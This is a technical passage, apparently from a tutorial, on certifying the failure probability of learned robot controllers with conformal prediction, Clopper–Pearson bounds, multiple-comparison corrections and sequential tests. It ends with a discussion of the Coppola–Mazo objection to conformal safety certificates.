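All three methods suit a predictor better than a controller. Recorded positions stay the same when the engineer retrains a model of the robot's motion. But if the engineer drops run 17 from a controller's training data and retrains, the new controller would have driven run 17 differently, and the recorded score no longer applies. In simulation the engineer could repeat run 17 with the same disturbances, but could just as easily generate a fresh run. In reinforcement learning, the data are also not exchangeable, because early runs come from a worse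 policy than later ones. These methods are therefore most useful for a component of a learned controller, such as a motion model, that is fitted to recordings from a fixed source.

### Which methods protect a single data set

Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, asked whether these methods share the stronger guarantee that Vovk had proved for split conformal prediction. They found that CV+ does, in a weaker form. For independent data and any training algorithm, its miss rate is at most

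2ε + √(2K ln(K/δ)/N),

except with probability δ. The proof treats each fold as a small calibration set. The model that scores a fold never saw it, so the errors within the fold are independent once that model is fixed, and their quantiles settle down as the fold grows. Combining the K folds doubles ε.

The CV+ bound is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 1000 data points, ten folds, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, it guarantees coverage of only 57%. Two folds raise this to 78%. If the engineer instead trains on 500 points and calibrates on the other 500, the exact binomial calculation guarantees 93%, and the looser Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 89%. The true coverage of CV+ is usually near or above 1−ε, but the engineer can certify only the coverage they can prove.

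No such bound exists for full conformal prediction or jackknife+. Bian and Barber prove that for any distribution in which no exact input recurs, some training algorithm makes either method fail on at least a fraction ε − 6√(ln N/N) of data sets, where it misses at least a fraction 1−1/N² of new points. When ε = 0.05 and N is large, about 5% of data sets therefore have almost no coverage, and the average coverage comes almost entirely from the other 95%.

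The construction works like a clock. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple version for full conformal prediction:

1. Divide the possible inputs into N equally likely sectors and number them from 0 to N−1, like hours on a clock face.
2. To score a point, add up the sector numbers of all the *other* points, going round the clock as often as necessary. The score is 1 if the hand stops in a danger zone that takes up slightly less than a fraction ε of the face, and 0 otherwise.
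3. For the new point, the others are exactly the N data points. The position of the hand therefore depends on the data set alone, and when it stops in the danger zone, *every* new point scores 1.
4. For a data point, the others include the new point and exclude the data point itself. Leaving out different points sends the hand to different places around the clock, so fewer than a fraction ε of the data points score 1, and the threshold is 0.

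A data set that puts the hand in the danger zone gives zero coverage, and any other data set gives full coverage. Split conformal prediction avoids this failure because its score formula cannot change with the calibration data.

The constants in Bian and Barber's theorem are so loose that, with ε = 0.05, it gives no guarantee until N reaches about 175,000. In the simpler version with N = 1000 and a danger zone of 24 sectors, at least 2% of data sets have zero coverage.

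Bian and Barber call this algorithm extremely unrealistic, so they also tested ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They used a tiny penalty, 500 data points and a 90% target, and ran 200 trials each with 125, 250, 500 and 1000 input variables.

With 500 variables and 500 data points, full conformal prediction and jackknife+ missed far more than the target of 10% of new points in a large share of trials. With other numbers of variables, both stayed close to the target. CV+ was too conservative at 500 variables. Split conformal prediction stayed near 10% throughout, even at 250 variables, where its model was least stable because it was trained on only 250 points.

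### Stability as the missing assumption

The failures occur when a small change in the data greatly changes the fitted model. Bian and Barber suggested that ruling this out might restore the guarantee, and Liang and Barber proved that it does.

They define stability by adding m data points to a training set of size N and measuring how far the prediction at an independent new point moves on average. Call this average movement β. The jackknife+ theorem concerns an interval that the engineer has widened by a margin γ on each side. Its miss rate is below

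ε + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2 min(N, m))) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3),

except with probability at most 3δ + (2β/γ)^(1/3). For full conformal prediction the same formula holds with a slightly different β, which measures the movement at a point that belongs to both training sets.

The number m matters because the proof uses the m extra points as an imaginary test set. When m is large, the miss rate on these points is close to the true miss rate for the given data set, whereas a single point would give almost no information about it. The proof then compares the models with models that are also trained on the test points. In this comparison all N+m points play the same role, so exchangeability applies again, and stability ensures that the two groups of models make similar predictions.

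The effect of adding a *single* point only has to shrink towards zero as N grows, which settles Bian and Barber's question. Liang and Barber also describe parallel work by Amann and colleagues, who use a different approach to prove finite-sample guarantees for the jackknife and jackknife+. Their approach allows training algorithms that depend on the order of the data, but needs some mild assumptions about the distribution.

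These theorems explain why jackknife+ usually behaves well, but at ordinary sample sizes their bounds are too loose to use in a safety case. Even if the algorithm were perfectly stable, with β = 0, the formula would add 14 percentage points to the miss-rate bound for 1000 data points at 95% confidence. To keep the last term of the bound below one percentage point, β would have to be about sixteen million times smaller than the margin γ.

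An engineer with a neural controller must also show that its training is stable. Proofs of stability exist for nearest-neighbour prediction and for ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cite Hardt and colleagues' 2016 proof for stochastic gradient descent, which holds only under limits on the loss function and the number of training steps. Liang and Barber note that most modern algorithms are too complex for this kind of analysis.

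Kim and Barber showed in 2023 that, without assumptions, any test that certifies stability from limited data has little more power than a random guess. Retraining the network without a tenth of the data can still reveal a problem if the results change a lot, but a small change does not certify stability.

A third option is to enforce stability by *bagging*, which means training many copies of the network on random subsets of the data and averaging their outputs. Liang and Barber prove a bound on β for any base algorithm with outputs between 0 and 1, including neural networks. With 10,000 data points, m = 100, and subsets of half the data, β is at most 0.05 plus 1/√B, where B is the number of copies. This bound is still far too large for the jackknife+ formula above.

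### Scoring each point before training on it

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) avoids the stability requirement for models that learn from a stream of data. The current model scores each new data point before training on it. To decide whether an outcome belongs in the prediction set, the method compares its score with that of every past data point, scoring both with the model as it stood just before that point arrived. The set includes the outcome if its score is higher in fewer than (1−ε)(N+1) of the N comparisons.

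Each comparison is scored by a model that neither of its points has influenced. For exchangeable data, average coverage is therefore at least 1−2ε however the model is trained, even if its architecture changes halfway through. Cheng and colleagues show that no better general guarantee is possible. If successive models come to rank most pairs of points in the same order, coverage approaches 1−ε. Coverage was very close to the target in an experiment with linear regression on 200 variables and streams of 40,000 points.

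For independent data, the method also has a training-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most 2ε + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(ε²(N+1))). With ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is uninformative at 1,000 points and guarantees coverage of 66% at 40,000 and 85% at a million. Every prediction also needs the scores from all the past models, which is a lot of computation for a controller that acts many times a second. The method lets the model change freely but requires a fixed data source, so it does not cover runs that a policy generates as it improves.

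The table compares the methods for 1000 data points and ε = 0.05.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed average coverage | Guaranteed coverage with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 500 for training and 500 for calibration | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| CV+ with ten folds | 10 | 88% | 57% |
| Jackknife+ | 1000 | 90% | none |
| Full conformal | one per candidate outcome | 95% | none |
| Rolling | 1, continually updated | 90% | none at this sample size |

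### Deciding how to use the data

For a safety certificate, splitting is almost always the right choice. The other methods give more accurate models and often narrower intervals, but they pay for this with the guarantee about the data set in hand. An engineer can work through the options in this order:

1. If fresh runs are available, as they usually are in simulation, use all existing data for training. Freeze the controller and the score formula, then collect a new calibration set.
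2. If the data are fixed, split them at random by whole runs. Where runs share a road layout or a test day, assign the whole layout or day to one side.
3. If the score has parameters to tune, set aside a third data set for them. When there are too few runs for that, list the candidate values in advance and divide δ by their number. Do not adjust network weights on the calibration set.
4. If a split would leave too little data to train a usable model, and average coverage is enough, use CV+ with a few large folds. This can suit a motion model fitted to a small set of hardware recordings. State the guarantee as 1−2ε, less the small correction for the number of folds.
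5. Use full conformal prediction or jackknife+ in a certificate only for average coverage, unless there is a proof that the training algorithm is stable and the resulting bound is still useful.

When every run has to serve for both training and certification, scenario optimization and PAC-Bayes bounds are alternatives built for that purpose.

The scores alone do not reveal how the engineer used the data, so the certificate needs a record of it:

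- which runs served for training, tuning and calibration, and whether the split was by run, layout or day;
- which version of the controller and score formula the certificate covers, and when the engineer froze them;
- the values of ε, E and δ, and the date of that choice;
- every quantity chosen with the help of the calibration set, and how many values the engineer tried;
- every earlier calibration on the same runs, including the ones that failed.

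Calibration runs can influence a controller without entering the training algorithm. If a controller misses its target and the engineer studies the worst calibration runs, changes the reward and retrains, those runs have shaped the new controller through the engineer's decisions. Certifying the new controller requires new calibration runs.

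## Bounding a controller's failure probability from fresh runs

A safety certificate has to state how often the controller fails, while a conformal threshold describes how bad the scores get. An engineer who has frozen the controller and can collect fresh runs can bound its failure probability b directly by counting failures. The calculation, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses only a pass or fail result from each run and doesn't require a conformal threshold.

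### Counting failures

1. Freeze the controller, along with anything else that affects the outcome, such as speed limits and fallback behavior.
2. Write down what counts as a failure before testing. The definition should cover awkward cases, such as a run that times out or one that the operator aborts. Choose N and the error probability δ at the same time.
3. Draw N independent runs from the stated test conditions, and keep all of them.
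4. Count the failures, k.
5. Find the value p for which P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k) = δ. This is the upper bound on b. If every run failed, the bound is 1.

The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the largest failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures in N runs is at least δ. As Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, the limits are quantiles of a Beta distribution. The upper bound is the 1−δ quantile of Beta(k+1, N−k), which a spreadsheet can compute directly.

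For the running example, with five failures in 1000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.05%. The certificate would read: "The failure probability under these test conditions is at most 1.05%, with 95% confidence." The bound is one-sided because a safety claim needs only an upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval splits δ between its two ends, so its upper end is higher, at 1.16%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) call this the holdout method in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. They stress that its bound depends on a count known only after the tests. The engineer therefore chooses N and δ in advance, but not ε or E.

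### Why the bound holds for every controller

The proof needs two facts about P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k), the chance of k or fewer failures in N runs. This probability falls as p rises, because a worse controller is less likely to produce so few failures, and it rises with k, because a larger k allows more outcomes. The upper bound therefore rises with k.

Let b be the true failure probability, whatever it is.

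1. The bound is wrong when it lies below b. By the first fact, this happens exactly when P(Bin(N, b) ≤ k) is less than δ.
2. By the second fact, if one value of k satisfies this condition, so does every smaller value. Let m be the largest count that satisfies it. The bound is then wrong exactly when the engineer observes m failures or fewer. If no count satisfies the condition, the bound is never wrong.
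3. The number of failures follows Bin(N, b), so the chance of observing m or fewer is P(Bin(N, b) ≤ m). This is less than δ, because m satisfies the condition in step 1.

The engineer never needs to know b or m. If b is 1% and N is 1000, the chance of four failures or fewer is 2.9% and the chance of five or fewer is 6.6%. So m is 4, and the bound is wrong for 2.9% of batches, within the permitted 5%. The remaining 2.1% goes unused because failures come in whole numbers. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) give essentially this proof in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* and note that only a method that adds its own randomness can improve on the bound.

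The same argument gives a pass-or-fail test, in which the engineer accepts the controller if the bound is below the required limit. A controller that misses the requirement passes with probability at most δ, but the fraction of accepted controllers that are unsafe can still exceed δ. For example, if a company tests a hundred controllers at δ = 0.05 and all of them narrowly miss the requirement, up to five will pass on average, and every controller that passes will be unsafe.

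### How many runs a claim needs

With no failures, the equation in step 5 becomes (1−p)^N = δ, so the minimum number of runs is the same as for a training-conditional conformal threshold. Each failure raises that minimum, as the table shows for 95% confidence.

| Failures observed | To certify 5% | To certify 1% | To certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
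| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

If none of N runs fails, the bound on the failure probability is roughly 3/N. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this rule to calculate that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion takes about three billion runs, all of them successful. Testing alone can therefore support claims of failure rates of a few percent or tenths of a percent, but not the extremely low rates expected of some safety-critical systems.

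Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the certified failure probability. Certifying a failure probability of at most 5% takes 59 failure-free runs at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%. In the running example, the same increase in confidence raises the bound from 1.05% to 1.31%. Halving the certified failure probability takes about twice as many runs.

The smallest possible test is often a bad choice, because a good controller can easily fail it. Suppose the failure probability must be at most 1% and the controller's true failure probability is 0.5%. The controller has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 299 runs with no failures allowed, but about a 57% chance of passing a test of 1,049 runs with up to five failures allowed. In both tests, a controller with a failure probability above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

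The exact bound also needs fewer runs than cruder inequalities. In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 4.4%. Budde and colleagues consider a two-sided 95% confidence interval that extends one percentage point either way. Hoeffding's inequality, which they call the Okamoto bound, always needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701.

### Where approximate intervals fail

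Textbooks often give the simpler Wald interval, which treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the observed rate r = k/N plus 1.645·√(r(1−r)/N). In the running example this limit is 0.87%, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that the data support a claim of 1%.

The approximation is worst when failures are rare. With no failures, the estimated spread is zero and so is the upper limit, which implies that the controller never fails. If b is 0.1%, about 37% of batches of 1000 runs will contain no failures. The limit will be wrong for all of those, so a nominal 95% limit is correct for only about 63% of batches. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warned about this in control engineering, noting that coverage can fall well below the stated level even for very large samples.

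More runs make the Wald limit more reliable only if they produce enough failures. With 10,000 runs and b = 0.01%, the expected number of failures is again one, and the limit is wrong 37% of the time, as before.

The Wilson interval is much better but still doesn't guarantee its stated coverage. Its one-sided 95% upper limit for 1000 failure-free runs is 0.27%, whereas the exact bound is 0.30%. If b is 0.28%, about 6% of batches contain no failures, so the Wilson limit falls below b more often than the 5% allowed. Budde and colleagues explain that the Wald, Wilson and several other common intervals achieve their stated coverage only on average over possible values of b. A certificate needs that coverage at the controller's actual value of b.

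Robotics papers commonly use such approximations. *DynamicManip* (2026) reports Wilson intervals from 100 simulated trials per setting, many for success rates near 50%, where the method works well. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses the bootstrap, redrawing the observed outcomes at random 10,000 times to measure how much the success rate varies. If every run succeeded, every redrawn sample is identical and the interval has zero width. These methods are adequate for policies that fail often, but not for certifying that a policy rarely fails.

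Specialist software does not always guarantee coverage by default. Budde and colleagues surveyed tools for *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of an event by simulating a model of the system. Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs defaulted to a method with guaranteed coverage. Only two of ten did so when the user specified a precision and the tool determined the number of runs.

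### Bounds on cost as well as failure

Pass or fail is a coarse summary of a run, so Vincent and colleagues also bound quantities computed from a numerical cost. The most useful is a quantile (called "value-at-risk" in finance and risk-sensitive control), such as the cost that 95% of runs stay below. To bound the τ quantile with confidence 1−δ, they sort the N costs from lowest to highest and take the one at the position of the training-conditional conformal threshold for E = 1−τ. With 1000 runs, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this is again the 962nd. They adapted their proof from conformal prediction, but the bound goes back to at least 1945.

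To bound the average cost, the engineer must also supply a maximum possible cost, because a disaster with probability one in a million could dominate the average without ever appearing in the test. The bound then treats the lowest-cost fraction √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) of the runs as if they had the maximum cost. For 1000 runs at 95% confidence, this fraction is 3.9%. With binary costs, this method would turn an observed failure rate of 0.5% into a bound of 4.4%, so failure probability should have its own bound.

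Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, with random starting states. For each bound, they estimated the true value from 10,000 runs, then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from a fresh batch of 100 runs, with δ = 0.2. Every bound held in at least 80% of the batches. The bounds on the quantile and the failure probability were close to the true values, while the bounds on the average and on the average of the worst cases were fairly loose.

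The pass-or-fail rule was also tested on Ant, a four-legged robot that had to keep its torso between two heights in at least 70% of runs. Each test used only ten runs and δ = 0.2, so a policy passed if it failed at most once. A policy that succeeds in exactly 70% of runs passes 15% of the time, and one that succeeds in 90% passes 74% of the time. The pass rates of 20 randomly generated policies, each tested 1000 times, closely followed the theoretical curve.

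These experiments confirm the arithmetic under the theorems' assumptions, which include a simulator that matches reality exactly, so simulation error needs a separate allowance.

### Choosing among several controllers

Engineers usually test several controllers, perhaps ten versions from different stages of training, and deploy the one with the fewest failures. A 95% bound computed from that controller's runs alone is then invalid, because its low failure count is partly due to luck.

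Suppose ten controllers all have b = 1%, and each gets its own 1000 runs. A controller's bound is false if the controller fails in four runs or fewer, which has a 2.9% chance of happening. The lowest of the ten bounds is false if any of them is, and the chance of that is about 25%.

The simplest remedy, as with a short list of tuning values, is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of candidates, M. All M bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ, so the engineer may choose any of the controllers for any reason. The correction doesn't require the bounds to be independent, so the engineer may test every candidate on the same starting states and disturbances, which also makes the comparison fairer.

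The cost grows slowly with the number of candidates. The figures below are for 95% overall confidence, and the runs are per candidate.

| Candidates | Error probability for each | Failure-free runs to certify 5% | Failure-free runs to certify 0.1% | Bound for 5 failures in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 2,995 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 104 | 5,296 | 1.41% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 7,598 | 1.73% |

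M must include every controller that could have won, even those that the engineer dropped after seeing their results.

Vincent and colleagues use the slightly less strict Šidák correction for candidates with separate, independent runs. It gives each bound an error probability of 1−(1−δ)^(1/M), which is 1.11% for 20 candidates and δ = 0.2, compared with 1% under Bonferroni. They also show that no correction is necessary if the candidates' costs never overlap, because the same candidate always wins. The correction matters most when the candidates are equally good. Luck alone then decides the winner, and the uncorrected confidence can fall to (1−δ)^M, or about 1% instead of 80% in the same example.

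They demonstrated the problem with a simulated Shadow Hand, a robotic hand that had to flip an egg-shaped object whose density and friction varied at random from run to run. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of movements, ran each 30 times, and selected the one with the lowest upper bound on the 70% quantile of cost, again with δ = 0.2. The uncorrected bound is the 24th smallest of the 30 costs, and the corrected bound is the 27th. Over 500 repetitions of the whole experiment, the uncorrected bound for the selected sequence was too low more than the allowed 20% of the time, while the corrected bound stayed within that limit.

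When runs are easy to collect, testing on a second batch is often better than correcting for the number of candidates. The engineer picks a winner by any method, then tests only that controller on fresh runs with the full δ. With the correction, ten candidates need 104 failure-free runs each to certify a failure probability of at most 5%, or 1,040 in total. Choosing the winner from 59 runs of each candidate and then testing it on 59 new ones takes 649. Testing the runner-up if the winner fails would be another attempt at certification, so the engineer should divide δ among the planned attempts in advance.

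Some families of candidates need no correction. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) considers a list of safety margins in which data that certify one margin also certify every larger one. If the method certifies any margin that is too small, it therefore also certifies the largest too-small margin. The chance of that error is at most δ, so the chance of any error is also at most δ, regardless of the list's length.

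### Stopping when the result looks good

The running example gives a bound of 1.05%. According to the table of sample sizes, 49 more runs without a failure would bring it down to 1%. That bound would be invalid if the engineer added the runs after seeing the first result, because the proof assumes that N does not depend on the outcomes, and the engineer would have stopped at 1000 if the first result had been better.

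For a 5% requirement, suppose the engineer checks the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run, stops as soon as it drops below 5%, and gives up after 153 runs. The controller passes if it has no failures in the first 59 runs, at most one in the first 93, at most two in the first 124, or at most three in all 153. A controller with b = 5% has just under a 5% chance of meeting each condition separately, but a 10.6% chance of meeting at least one. If the engineer never gives up, this controller is certain to pass eventually.

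Budde and colleagues describe a valid two-step alternative for reaching a chosen precision. The engineer uses part of δ for a rough first estimate, calculates from that estimate how many more runs are needed, and uses the rest of δ for the final interval.

A more flexible approach keeps a running measure of evidence that stays valid after every run. One simple version for the 5% requirement works like a bet against the claim that b is 5% or more:

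1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. After each success, multiply it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. After each failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
3. Certify the controller if the capital ever reaches 20.

If b is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If b is higher, the bet loses money on average. In both cases, the chance of the capital *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. Here 1/δ is 20, so the false certification rate is at most 5%, no matter how often the engineer checks. The 0.99 and 0.01 come from a guess that the true failure probability is about 1%. A bad guess slows the test but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the engineer makes the guess in advance.

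This test passes after 73 runs with no failures, 113 with one or 153 with two. A plan that fixes the number of runs in advance would need 59, 93 or 124. The extra runs allow testing to continue after an unlucky start.

Statisticians call such methods *anytime-valid*. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that all intervals in a sequence are correct with probability 1−δ if and only if, under every stopping rule based on the data so far, the interval at the stopping time is correct with that probability. The forward direction is immediate. The converse follows from the rule that stops at the first wrong interval. If this rule stops at a wrong interval with probability at most δ, then the chance that any interval is ever wrong is at most δ.

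### Comparing policies with few hardware trials

Robotics researchers often have only 20 to 40 hardware trials per policy. Even thirty trials without a failure cannot certify a failure probability below 9.5%, so most recent work on small samples addresses the easier question of which of two policies is better.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that checks the results after each pair of trials. The user sets the error rate and a maximum number of trials, and a computer calculates in advance which success counts justify stopping at each step. In simulations, STEP kept to its 5% error rate, while a standard fixed-sample test exceeded that rate when applied after every trial.

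Over 50 trials, an early version of a towel-folding robot's policy succeeded 56% of the time and a later version 92%. With STEP, 19 to 23 trials of each would have been enough to conclude that the later version was better, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. For two policies that placed a carrot on a plate with success rates of 68% and 76%, 100 trials of each were not enough to decide which was better. In a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, STEP needed 225 trials, compared with 329 and 417 for two earlier sequential methods.

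Partial credit can speed up a comparison of two policies, because recording how much of a task each policy completed gives more information than recording only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method that applies the betting approach to any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, N-SCORE multiplies the capital by 1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. On existing robot data, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-sample tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of binary success.

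Ranking many policies brings back the problem of multiple candidates, since seven policies form 21 pairs and 20 policies form 190. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of the extra trials that a Bonferroni correction requires by reusing the error allowance. Once the method settles a comparison, it passes that comparison's share of δ to those still unsettled. It also directs new trials to the pairs that look easiest to settle with their current allowance. On one set of four policies, it needed half as many hardware trials as Bonferroni.

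The results also show that a typical leaderboard can rank policies without enough evidence to separate them. RoboArena, a crowd-sourced robot benchmark, ranks policies with a statistical model of human preferences that always produces a complete order. With 5,106 trials of seven policies, AnyRank could separate only the bottom two from the rest at 90% confidence. The top five, with average scores between 0.40 and 0.46, were indistinguishable.

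Comparing two policies doesn't certify either, since the better one may still fail too often. Simulation can help estimate a single policy's performance when hardware runs are limited. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that runs many simulations and repeats a random subset of them on hardware. It estimates real performance as the average simulated score plus the average difference between real and simulated scores in the matched pairs. The interval for real performance accounts for the uncertainty in both averages, so a biased simulator does not invalidate it.

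The benefit of simulation depends on how well it predicts individual outcomes. In one pick-and-place experiment with 60 matched pairs and 700 additional simulations, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Simulation narrowed the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. In another experiment, where the correlation was about −0.05, simulation brought no improvement.

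For rare failures, the number of hardware trials still limits how tight the bound can be. Even if simulation correctly predicted all 60 real outcomes, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of runs with a real failure that the simulator misses would be 4.9%.

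## Conformal certificates of failure probability and the objection to them

Several control papers have used conformal prediction to certify a failure probability, although counting failures is enough. Later papers follow the derivation in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal. In 2025 Coppola and Mazo argued that such certificates are invalid. Their criticism of the proof is correct, but the main bound still holds because it is identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound. Two other claims based on the same formula are false.

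### A certificate for a learned safe set

Lin and Bansal start from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that assigns a value to every state of a machine. The value is the smallest distance to danger over the run from that state, assuming the best possible control. If the value is zero or less, no controller can avoid a collision within the time horizon. These states form the *backward reachable tube*, and every state outside it is safe.

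The traditional way to compute these values uses a grid over the state space. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method becomes impractical beyond about five. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to approximate the value function instead. The network also provides a controller, which always steers towards states with higher values. But the network makes errors, so some of the states it classifies as safe lead to a collision.

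The paper's main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes nine dimensions in total. A collision occurs when any two cars come within 0.25 of each other. To certify the learned controller, the engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a level, and take all states whose learned value is at or above it as the candidate safe set.
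2. Draw N independent starting states from this set.
3. Simulate the learned controller from each state and record the smallest distance to danger.
4. Count the k runs in which this distance is zero or less.
5. Choose δ, then report the smallest E for which P(Bin(N, E) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

Under the certificate, at most a fraction E of the set is unsafe, with confidence 1−δ. The simulated cars have no random disturbances, so the starting state alone determines the outcome of a run. The failure probability b is therefore the share of the safe set from which the learned controller crashes, weighted by the distribution used in step 2. The bound also covers states from which even a perfect controller would crash, since the learned controller crashes there too.

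In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision. The paper reports, at 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. The test used 3,684,118 samples because that is the smallest number of failure-free runs that can certify a set as 99.999% safe with δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the value used in the paper's case studies.

An earlier method by the same two authors could certify a set only if the sample contained no failures, so a few errors by the network could rule out most of the state space. In the three-car example, the earlier method certified a safe volume of 0.56 at the 99.999% level. Allowing some failures increased the volume to 0.81 and lowered the certified safety level only to 99.974%.

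### Where the proof uses conformal prediction

Step 5 is the Clopper–Pearson calculation under another name, but Lin and Bansal derive it from conformal prediction. Their score is the smallest distance to danger with its sign reversed, so safe runs have negative scores. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Set the significance level to ε = (k+1)/(N+1).
2. The threshold is then the score at position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ = N−k. This is the highest score among the safe runs, or the narrowest escape in the sample.
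3. By the marginal guarantee, a new run scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−ε = (N−k)/(N+1).
4. By the Beta law, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution.
5. The threshold is negative, so every run that scores at or below it is safe. The paper concludes that the safe fraction follows the same Beta distribution and reads the certificate from its lower tail.

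Coppola and Mazo point out that ε depends on k in step 1, although the engineer must fix it in advance. The conditions of the theorems applied in steps 3 and 4 therefore no longer hold.

The Beta law can be badly wrong. Suppose b is 2% and the engineer samples 100 runs. About 13% of such samples contain no failures, and for those samples step 4 gives a Beta(100, 1) distribution, which puts 87% probability on coverage above 98%. But coverage cannot exceed 98%, because the prediction set contains only safe runs and only 98% of all runs are safe.

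Lin and Bansal also prove the bound by scenario optimization, and that proof has the same gap. They discard the k failed samples, but the theorem they rely on requires the number of discarded samples to be fixed in advance.

### Confidence earned by predicting everything

Fixing ε in advance would repair the first four steps, but Coppola and Mazo have a deeper objection, based on the difference between a prediction set and an interval for b. The conformal guarantee can hold for a dangerous controller because the prediction set includes the failures.

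Suppose an engineer with 1000 runs and binary scores wants to certify b ≤ 1%. The engineer sets E = 0.01 and uses the 996th smallest score as the threshold, which gives a confidence of 97.1%. If b is actually 2%, more than 99.99% of batches contain at least five failures. The 996th score is then 1, so the prediction set contains every possible run and its coverage is 100%. The conformal guarantee therefore holds almost every time, even though the controller fails at twice the 1% limit.

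Coppola and Mazo make the point with the smallest useful example, two calibration runs with binary scores. With ε = 2/3, the threshold is the smaller of the two scores.

| Failures in two runs | Probability | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1−b)² | 0 | safe runs only |
| 1 | 2b(1−b) | 0 | safe runs only |
| 2 | b² | 1 | all runs |

Vovk's theorem guarantees that the set covers at least a fraction 1−E of new runs, with confidence E². For E = 0.9, this means coverage of at least 10% with 81% confidence.

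If b is at most 0.9, both possible prediction sets cover at least 10% of runs, so the guarantee always holds. If b is 0.95, the set of safe runs covers only 5%, so the guarantee holds only when both runs fail and the prediction set contains everything, ruling nothing out. This happens in 0.95², or about 90%, of draws, which is more than the required 81%.

Now suppose that b is 0.95 and the engineer sees one failure and one success. The prediction set contains only safe runs. Coppola and Mazo object to concluding from this that b is at most 0.9 with 81% confidence, because b is fixed. The interval from 0 to 0.9 does not contain 0.95, and repeating the experiment will not change that, so the 81% confidence cannot apply to this interval.

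They also checked the example by simulation, using 99 values of E and setting b slightly above or below each one. For every value they drew 50,000 pairs of calibration runs. Vovk's theorem held throughout, but when b was above E, the prediction sets reached the required coverage only by including everything. Coppola and Mazo conclude that training-conditional conformal prediction does not give valid safety guarantees, and they recommend standard binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson instead.

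### A fixed threshold gives a valid test

The objection shows that a single prediction set is not a confidence interval for b, but the engineer can still use the set to decide whether to issue a certificate. Neither paper gives the derivations that follow, which need only the binomial distribution.

With E and ε fixed before testing and J = ⌊ε(N+1) − 1⌋ as in Vovk's theorem, the rule certifies b ≤ E if the prediction set contains only safe runs, and otherwise certifies nothing. The set contains only safe runs exactly when the threshold score is a success, which means that at most J of the N runs failed. The rule therefore certifies b ≤ E exactly when k ≤ J.

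If b is at most E, any certificate the rule issues is true. If b is greater than E, the rule issues a false certificate with probability P(Bin(N, b) ≤ J). This is no more than P(Bin(N, E) ≤ J), which is Vovk's δ, because a higher failure probability makes J or fewer failures less likely. The rule therefore issues a false certificate with probability at most δ, whatever the value of b.

The same result follows from the conformal guarantee. When b exceeds E, a set containing only safe runs has coverage below 1−E. Every false certificate is therefore a coverage failure, and the theorem limits such failures to at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. The trivial predictions do not weaken this result, because the engineer gets no certificate in those cases.

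In the earlier example with 1000 runs and b = 2%, the prediction set includes failures in almost every batch. In those batches the coverage guarantee holds, and the engineer correctly rejects the dangerous controller by issuing no certificate.

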